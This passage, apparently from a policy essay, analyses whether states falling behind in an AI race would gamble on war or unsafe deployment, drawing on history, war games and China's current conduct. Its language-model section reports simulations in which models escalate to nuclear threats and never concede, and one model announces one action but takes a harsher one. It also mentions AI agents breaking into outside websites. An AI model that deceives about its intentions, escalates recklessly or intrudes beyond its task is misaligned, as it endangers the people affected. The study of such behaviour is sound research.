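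MacDonald and Parent count at least 11 and at most 15 of the 18 states as having retrenched. The other three to seven did not, although a state can keep up its commitments without attacking anyone. Six of the 15 later regained their former rank, and no other state in the group did. In later work, MacDonald and Parent also argued that deeper declines lead to more retrenchment, the opposite of what we would expect if desperation usually made states aggressive.

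Eighteen cases are too few to establish a reliable rate. Even if they were independent draws from a large population, the true share of declining powers that retrench could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 94 percent. They are not independent, because the same few great powers appear more than once. Retrenchment also may not have caused the recoveries, since states with healthier economies may have been both more willing to retrench and more likely to recover.

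Kyle Haynes and William Thompson challenged MacDonald and Parent's conclusions in *International Security* in 2012. One problem is that MacDonald and Parent measure power by economic output. When the United States overtook Britain in the 1870s, it had a small army and did not threaten Britain's survival. A state can fall in such a ranking without expecting its rival to be able to impose anything on it, so the declines in the sample are less threatening than losing a race for a decisive advantage would be.

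Dale Copeland studied a narrower group of states in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. He argued that major wars usually begin when a militarily dominant state expects a steep decline it cannot reverse, as he believes Germany did in 1914. Most of MacDonald and Parent's declining states did not fit that description. The studies can be reconciled if ordinary decline leads to retrenchment, but war becomes more likely when a state is still strong enough to win and expects that it soon won't be. A state trailing in AI would often already be too weak to win.

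### Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because governments could see that a rival was close to getting a dangerous technology and decide whether to stop it by force. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. The table lists the best-known attacks, including some outside their study.

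| Date | Attacker | Target | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Did the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain, Norwegian saboteurs and the United States | Heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway | No | No |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | No | No |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Yes | No |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Bushehr reactors, Iran | No | No |
| 1991 | United States and allies | Iraqi nuclear sites | Yes | No |
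| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona reactor, Israel | No | Yes |
| 2007 | Israel | Reactor in Syria | Yes | No |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iranian nuclear sites | Yes | No |

Only the attacks of 1981, 2007 and 2025 began outside an active war between the attacker and the target. In each, a nuclear-armed state attacked one without nuclear weapons. This supports Burdette and Demelash's judgement that states have more reason to attack to preserve a nuclear monopoly than to prevent one.

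The only attack in the table on a nuclear-armed state came from Iraq, which fired missiles towards Dimona while it was losing badly in the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles missed the reactor, and some carried concrete instead of explosives, so the attack looks more like defiance than a serious attempt to destroy Israel's nuclear programme.

Governments considered more attacks on nuclear programmes than they carried out. In 1963 American officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against China's, but Khrushchev was not interested. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against a unilateral strike in September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test. In 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The United States also considered bombing North Korea's reactor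 in 1994, before the two governments reached an agreement.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack a target, or consider attacking it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if their foreign-policy interests were very different, and if the target's government was highly autocratic. These are signs of what Stafford and colleagues call enmity. States did not target every neighbour that made technical progress.

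For two of the Israeli attacks, we can compare the leader's domestic troubles with the rival's progress. Prime Minister Menachem Begin bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, three weeks before an election. But the reactor was due to start operating within months, and Begin feared that his opponent, if elected, would not order the attack. The timing therefore fits both a preventive attack and an effort to stay in office.

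The 2007 attack is easier to interpret, and fear of the reactor explains it better than domestic politics does. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert was deeply unpopular after the previous year's war in Lebanon, so he had good reason to want a public success. But a leader trying to impress his supporters would hardly have hidden the attack, and Israel did not officially acknowledge it until 2018, hoping its silence would let Syria avoid retaliating.

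India and Pakistan provide a precedent for the commitments that Mazarr proposes for AI projects. In the 1980s each had reason to fear an attack on its nuclear facilities, and in 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's. They have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, even during serious conflict. But AI projects would be harder to list than nuclear facilities, which are few, because a state can run an AI project in data centres that also serve ordinary customers.

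### The Soviet Union after Hiroshima

Changes in economic rank usually take decades. The fastest shift in the modern record began in August 1945, when the United States showed that it had an atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union lacked. Even this was slower than the shift some people fear from AI. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and its monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949.

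Joseph Stalin ordered a crash effort to build a bomb rather than attack the American programme, which he had no good way to reach. His scientists saved time by copying an American design that spies had obtained. The United States had the stronger motive for a preventive attack, since it was about to lose its nuclear monopoly. Some American officers and officials argued for one, but President Harry Truman's government rejected the idea.

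Stalin's nuclear programme took serious risks with safety. From 1949 its plutonium plant in the Urals released radioactive waste into the Techa River, on which tens of thousands of villagers depended. Suddenly at a disadvantage, the Soviet state hurried and let its own people bear the danger. The American plant at Hanford also released radioactive material, so falling behind was not the only cause of carelessness. Neither government was knowingly risking a disaster that would have destroyed it.

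## War games and simulated crises over advanced AI

No government has yet lost a race for strategic AI, so war games substitute for historical evidence of how one would react. Designers invent a crisis, players act as governments or companies, and facilitators decide the outcome of each move. The most relevant moves are those of the trailing team, which can cut safety measures, sabotage its rival, attack, bargain or concede. Few published accounts of AI games report those moves separately.

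### What trailing teams have done

Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and their colleagues designed Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. In the published lessons, facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years report that players repeatedly reached international agreements, which then came under strain. The facilitators also concluded that cybersecurity was critical to how the race went.

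According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments in the game sometimes use military action when they see themselves falling behind. Human players therefore find armed attack by a trailing state plausible enough to try. The facilitators described recurring patterns but did not count how often trailing teams chose each option, so we cannot tell how often those teams attacked or whether they did so more often than leading ones.

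Gruetzemacher told Axios that governments can still prioritize safety if they treat it as part of national security. He also called race conditions "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". A trailing team's choices may depend a good deal on which American government it thinks it faces.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development accelerates very quickly. In it, China, the trailing state, steals a leading American model. The forecasters chose that plot with the games in mind, but readers cannot infer from it how many trailing teams tried theft.

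*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a player's account of a game set in the same world, describes about a dozen people around a table. Their roles included a US president, his chief of staff, a single representative of the whole AI safety field, and a rogue AI, played by the narrator. With so many roles, a trailing government may get only one player and a few minutes of attention.

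After another game of this type, a participant wrote that the team playing China had been less bold than it could have been. He or she thought China's position was rough and wanted to play again, pushing harder for a deal early on. This is one person's opinion of one game, but it suggests that a trailing state's boldest move may be to offer a deal. None of these accounts reports how often teams chose sabotage, the response on which the case for mutual assured AI malfunction depends.

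### RAND's games without a trailing team

RAND has run many more games than anyone else who has published on the subject. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasted two hours, so the average game had at least 13 players. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND now puts the total in the hundreds on its page for the *"Day After" AGI Games*.

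In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, staff write a crisis and players must recommend an American response while acting as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of these exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses a third to examine how well prepared the American government is.

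Because everyone plays the American government, the designers script any rival's actions, including any attack by China. The format is better suited to studying the leading state, for instance whether its officials think of reassuring a frightened rival or only of defending against it.

RAND has also run exercises with officials from countries that actually trail in AI. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. However, the officials were responding to a crisis that AI had caused or enabled, and did not have to decide what to do about losing a race.

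### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. This matters because governments may consult such systems in a crisis. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support their decisions, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In November 2025, a group at George Mason University ran a game about an Arctic crisis with defence attachés from NATO countries to test whether an AI system could play a hostile state credibly. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes the exercise.

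Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

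Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrendering completely to launching a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. A side won outright if it gained a large enough territorial advantage. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

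Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its most extreme action in a typical game without a deadline was to move nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically went at least as far as threatening the rival's cities. It reached or passed the level of limited nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the type of game made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur only about three times in 1,000. That calculation treats all the appearances as independent, although two of the six came from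 a single game in which GPT-5.2 played both sides.

One game with a 12-turn deadline closely resembles gambling for resurrection. On turn 11, Claude had about four of the five points of territory it needed for total victory, and it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright. Gemini made a similar mistake in two other games, forecasting restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated. If people reason this way, a leading state could mistake a trailing state's patience for acceptance of defeat.

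Losing alone did not have this effect. In a game that GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself without a deadline, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns, but neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude escalated sharply on turn 40 of another such game, when its position was catastrophic and no turns remained. It announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened the rival's cities. A trailing state that does not expect defeat by a particular date may likewise keep stalling, and become more dangerous once it believes that its rival is about to reach a decisive advantage.

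The models still treated all-out nuclear war differently from lesser nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, the top of the scale, twice, but only because the game sometimes made a nuclear move more extreme to represent accidents. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. Gemini did so by the fourth turn of a 15-turn game, so a looming deadline is a poor explanation for that choice. In the scenario given to both players, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

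In roughly 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the scale's eight concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest option they chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did about 7 percent of the time.

### How the rules reward a gamble

Payne finds the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the game's rules partly explain it. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory. The models did not see the numbers behind this rule, but they could see how territory changed during the game. Threatening cities gained less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Neither side could win by making a deal, so a losing model had nothing to gain from offering one. In Goemans and Fey's bargaining game, by contrast, the stronger side can sometimes buy peace.

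The scenarios also encouraged risk-taking. In one, the players were told that the side holding more territory at the deadline would win control of vital minerals and the loser would get nothing. In another, defeat meant imprisonment or execution for the leaders, and the instructions said that "all options must be considered". Goemans and Fey describe a losing leader in this position, and the models gambled as that leader would.

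Payne's game also made a shared disaster almost impossible, because it counted nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose the most extreme action in the same turn. That never happened, and all 21 games had a winner, including those in which a model launched an all-out nuclear attack. A losing state would face a very different choice if it expected its own cities to be destroyed as well.

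Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from that of the story, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. The scenarios with deadlines included threats of annihilation and the overthrow of the government, while those without mostly involved a possible loss of standing. The best evidence for an effect of time pressure comes from the 12-turn standoff, where the stakes were a serious strategic defeat but not destruction. GPT-5.2 escalated there too, although the instructions for one side said that its conventional forces were weaker and that it had to rely on nuclear deterrence.

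A fairer test would give the same model the same story with and without a deadline, and let the two sides agree on a settlement. Researchers have begun to study other kinds of decisions, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

### Do language models share the human attitude to loss?

The models in Payne's crisis games may have gambled because they were facing losses, as prospect theory predicts, or because the rules made gambling the best way to win. The games cannot distinguish between these explanations. Payne tested the theory more directly in a 2025 paper, *An analysis of AI decision under risk*. He reported that prospect theory often predicted how language models chose between risky options, and that describing an outcome as a gain or a loss affected their choices more in military scenarios than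 in civilian ones.

Language models learn from human writing, including many accounts of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, so a model may repeat answers from its training data when given a similar problem. For a government that asks a model for advice, the cause of these answers matters less than their effect. If the description of a crisis changes the advice, a leader who already wants to gamble can get support by describing the crisis as the last chance to avoid defeat.

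Studies from 2024, which used models that are now obsolete, reached conflicting results about whether AI was more aggressive than people. In one experiment that Payne summarises, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) found the reverse in a game about the Taiwan Strait. Its human players kept escalating and showed they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the conflict. The difference suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of model and the design of the game. Companies have also replaced the models Payne tested, so his findings may not apply to the systems that governments consult next.

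### What a game can and cannot show

War games are a good way for a leading state to learn, before a crisis, which options officials might consider. If several teams independently think of bombing a rival's data centres, real officials probably will too. Games can also show which sequences of events experienced people find believable and where they misunderstand each other.

A war game cannot show how likely a real government is to gamble, because the players do not lose office or lives if their decisions end in disaster. They also know that the game will end soon, so they have less reason to protect a position that a government could hold for years. This probably makes players more reckless than governments. But some may be more cautious, because they have joined an exercise about AI risk and know that their colleagues are watching.

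A game's designers or facilitators set its odds. If a facilitator gives an attack on a data centre an even chance of success, the trailing team's choice is some evidence of how people respond to those odds, but not of whether the odds are accurate.

The designer's assumption that the winner will gain a decisive advantage has an even larger effect, and largely determines whether players will gamble before the game begins. Suppose a player cares only about winning, and the rules give control of the world to the first team to build superintelligence. For that player, a rival's victory and a shared disaster are equally bad, so enmity is 1. By the earlier one-step calculation, the player should gamble even with a 90 percent chance of disaster and only a 1 percent chance of winning.

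Researchers could test how much this assumption matters by running two versions of a game. In one, the trailing state would lose everything, and in the other it would keep its nuclear deterrent and much of its trade. Suppose 60 percent of trailing teams gambled in the first version and 30 percent in the second. Researchers would need about 42 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total, about 84 games, is nearly twice as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators drew on. Language models could play that many games cheaply, but researchers would first have to show that the models gamble in the same circumstances as people.

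## How governments behind in AI have acted so far

A real government has to judge for itself whether it is about to lose, whereas the designers of a war game can tell the players. Outsiders also see only part of what the government does next. China is the most important case because it is the only trailing state near the AI frontier.

### What a gamble would look like from outside

A government gambling on unsafe deployment might suspend safety rules for its national developers, or order its army and ministries to use untested systems. One trying to stop the leading state's project might sabotage data centres or threaten force. A government that was not gambling would keep or tighten its rules, negotiate, or spread existing AI through its economy without racing to build the most advanced systems.

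Governments publish their regulations but hide sabotage and some military projects, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. Good public conduct is therefore only weak evidence of restraint.

Loosening a rule is a gamble only if officials believe the change makes a disaster more likely and accept that risk to catch up. Governments also deregulate to help companies earn money.

### How far behind China is

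Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The American company Anthropic expects other developers, including foreign ones, to match its Mythos model within six to 18 months, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026). Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic has a stake in this question, because it campaigns for tighter export controls to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

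China seems to be further behind in chips. Ferguson points out that China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML, so it cannot make advanced chips cheaply in large numbers. In November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But China generates more than enough electricity, builds data centres quickly and has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need.

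The gap in chips could matter more than the gap in models, because it affects how far behind China expects to fall. Anthropic calculates that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If Chinese leaders believed that, they might expect a gap of months to grow to years.

Their public statements give little sign of such a belief. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China had to face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. A year later a foreign ministry spokesman called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the September summit in Washington, state media and commentators claimed that the Americans wanted to talk about AI because they feared China was gaining the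 upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

Governments boast in public regardless of what they think in private. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, also believes China is close enough to think it can catch up.

### Regulation and adoption in China

China has kept binding rules on AI while trying to catch up. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have been responsible for what it produces, and those whose services could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

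These rules mainly protect political control and social order. A government could enforce them strictly and still let a laboratory or the army take dangerous risks with a powerful system. Chinese standards bodies published a framework in September 2025 that does discuss the loss of human control over AI, but it is not binding.

China is also promoting wide adoption of AI. The government's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. If Chinese leaders think that using AI widely matters more than inventing the best model, they would see losing the race to the frontier as a smaller loss and have less reason to gamble. But Chinese companies continue to build frontier models, and the state pays for a domestic chip industry.

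The army is more worrying. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says it has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his warning that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. This resembles the gamble of handing military decisions to unreliable systems, but falling behind cannot be the only reason armies take this risk, because the leading state is doing much the same. In January 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan for an "AI-first" fighting force, and in September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

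### Chip controls and Taiwan

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Two days later Xi greeted President Donald Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen, breaking with nearly five decades of precedent.

Chinese officials had reason to court Trump. They saw divisions within his administration behind the latest controls, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). She thought China needed to negotiate "night and day" with the officials friendliest to it and avoid restricting rare-earth exports again. In May, *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International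 Studies, an American think tank, had similarly described Xi's diplomacy as an effort to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

China's restrictions on mineral exports are ordinary bargaining. It can cut exports in stages and resume them if it gets a deal, whereas Japan had no comparable leverage over the United States in 1941. A state that can hurt its rival in small, reversible ways has less need for desperate measures. China has also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence. Bessent attributes the low orders to China's effort to build its own chips.

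Ferguson fears a more dangerous response. He argues that Xi could reasonably expect the United States to strike, perhaps with a cyberattack, before China completes its military build-up, and might decide to act first. The obvious target would be Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most sophisticated chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the Americans to decide whether to resist.

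Such a move would be a gamble, because a dispute over customs could become a war between nuclear powers. But Ferguson offers no direct evidence that China is planning such a move for this reason. He compares the present to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when Stalin built his own bomb instead of attacking. At Shenzhen, Xi pursued his aims on Taiwan by pressing Trump, who said the United States did not support the island's independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

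### What the AI dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first session during trade negotiations in New York in September, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. At their Washington summit later that week, the two presidents formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for all AI.

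The announcements did not define "incident". Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that both sides planned to discuss specific questions in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). These included what counts as a serious risk, how quickly each side must report a system that escapes control, and what happens if a side fails to report one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

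A working channel between the US and China could keep an AI accident from starting a war. In 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents did the same to Chinese infrastructure, China might mistake the accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

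In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026 added a broader understanding. Bessent told an interviewer the next day that Trump and Xi both wanted a human involved in any decision to launch a major military operation. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA. China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

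UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the Chinese and US governments would hold the next session of their AI dialogue on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri urged them in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that would be directly relevant to the danger of unsafe deployment. The measures announced by then did not require either country to slow down, test a model or let the other inspect anything.

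China's willingness to talk is still some evidence that it is not about to gamble, but China gives up little by talking. A trailing state gains from any rule that slows the leading one, so Xi would have reason to call for safeguards even if he were indifferent to the danger. He would give stronger evidence of restraint by accepting limits on Chinese developers that the United States had not accepted for its own.

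### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Russia

The European Union has the most extensive AI law of any major economy and is much further behind in AI than China. Ferguson writes that the French company Mistral is effectively the EU's only AI developer, and that its best model ranked 114th on one leaderboard in mid-2026. The EU has loosened its law somewhat, postponing the duties on high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. European officials argued that companies needed simpler rules to compete, so fear of falling behind probably played a part. But the delay mostly concerns uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which could harm many people without causing a shared disaster.

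Britain has passed no law governing the most powerful models. In February 2025 it joined the United States in declining to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. That month it also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute still tests leading models for dangerous abilities. It depends on American companies for access to many of them, which gives Britain a reason to cooperate with the leading state.

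We can learn little about gambling from either case, because the EU and Britain are American allies. They may resent depending on American technology, but they do not expect an American victory to destroy them. They have little enmity toward the United States, so both theory and common sense predict that they will hold back.

Russian President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and in November 2025 he said that Russia must not depend on foreign models. Russia is presumably very hostile to the United States, and its war in Ukraine shows that it will accept large risks. But it is too far behind for a rushed deployment to win the race, so that gamble would make little sense.

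A state does not need a competitive AI model to carry out sabotage or delegate military decisions to AI. In December 2024 Russia was one of only three states to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons. The vote kept open its option to use such weapons, but a state at war has reasons to want them whether or not it is behind in AI.

### Why the leading state refused to slow down

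American officials often justify their refusal to regulate AI by pointing to China. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop US states from obstructing a strategy of "global AI dominance". On 21 May Trump postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to interfere with that lead. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

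Bessent said that if the United States did not win in AI, "then it's game over". After the Shenzhen summit he said that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence against them was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump saying at about the same time that "whoever wins SI wins".

Bessent takes the danger seriously and concludes that the United States must go faster. States in Tan's model do the same when each believes its own system is safer.

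Yet Trump also says that the United States leads "by a lot". In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a lead like that makes a state careful. An administration that still refuses to slow down may privately doubt that the lead will last, think the danger is small, or have other priorities. Trump told an interviewer that he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", an argument about wealth that has little to do with China.

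Domestic politics does not obviously force Trump to race. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans wanted AI regulated, and 60 percent of Trump's voters said they were worried about how fast it was developing. The pressure to race comes from a narrower group. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder, raised more than $125 million in a year to argue that regulation would help China overtake the United States. A president who depended more on such donors than on voters could still fear that slowing down would hurt him politically.

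Confidence can also make a leading state more willing to negotiate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks with China, although Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely. If Chan is right, China's progress could make the United States less cooperative at the same time as it eases China's desperation.

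### Unwilling to gamble, or not yet losing

China's conduct fits two explanations. Its leaders may be unwilling to risk a shared disaster even to avoid defeat, much as Gorbachev chose to retrench when the Soviet Union fell behind. Or they may be willing to take that risk but have not needed to, because they still expect to catch up.

The present calm is only weak evidence that a government behind in AI would not gamble when facing decisive defeat, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we start with a 50 percent chance that a government would gamble in that position. Suppose also that a government that would never gamble always looks calm, and that one that would gamble if desperate still looks calm 90 percent of the time while it believes it can catch up. Seeing calm behaviour should then lower our estimate that the government would gamble only from 50 to 47 percent. If it believed it was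 about to lose for good, and a gambling government would then look calm only 30 percent of the time, the same behaviour would lower the estimate to 23 percent.

China's restraint is therefore weak evidence until there is reason to think its leaders expect decisive defeat. The public record better supports the view that they do not yet expect it. The Chinese government calls itself a leading AI power, and its companies' models remain months behind. The government seems to be playing for time, which makes sense only if it expects time to help.

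Some future observations would help to separate the two explanations, provided that China's position had clearly worsened first.

| What China does after its position worsens | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Officials conclude in private that China cannot catch up, but keep safety rules and invest in adoption | Unwilling to gamble |
| China lets foreigners inspect its own most advanced projects | Unwilling to gamble |
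| China exempts its leading developers from safety tests, or orders the army to use untested systems | Willing once it expects to lose |
| China starts customs inspections around Taiwan soon after losing access to chips | Willing once it expects to lose |

Friendly summits and calls for human control would not help tell the two kinds of government apart, since either kind would find them useful. A ban on mineral exports would not help either, because it is a normal move in a trade dispute.

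China's position in AI could worsen fairly soon. Its trade truce with the United States runs until 10 January 2027, and the new Congress meets the same month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, says that Democrats are signalling they will press for stricter controls on advanced chips. If those controls work, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen within a year or two. Chinese leaders might not see that as a decisive defeat, because they would still have nuclear weapons and a large economy.
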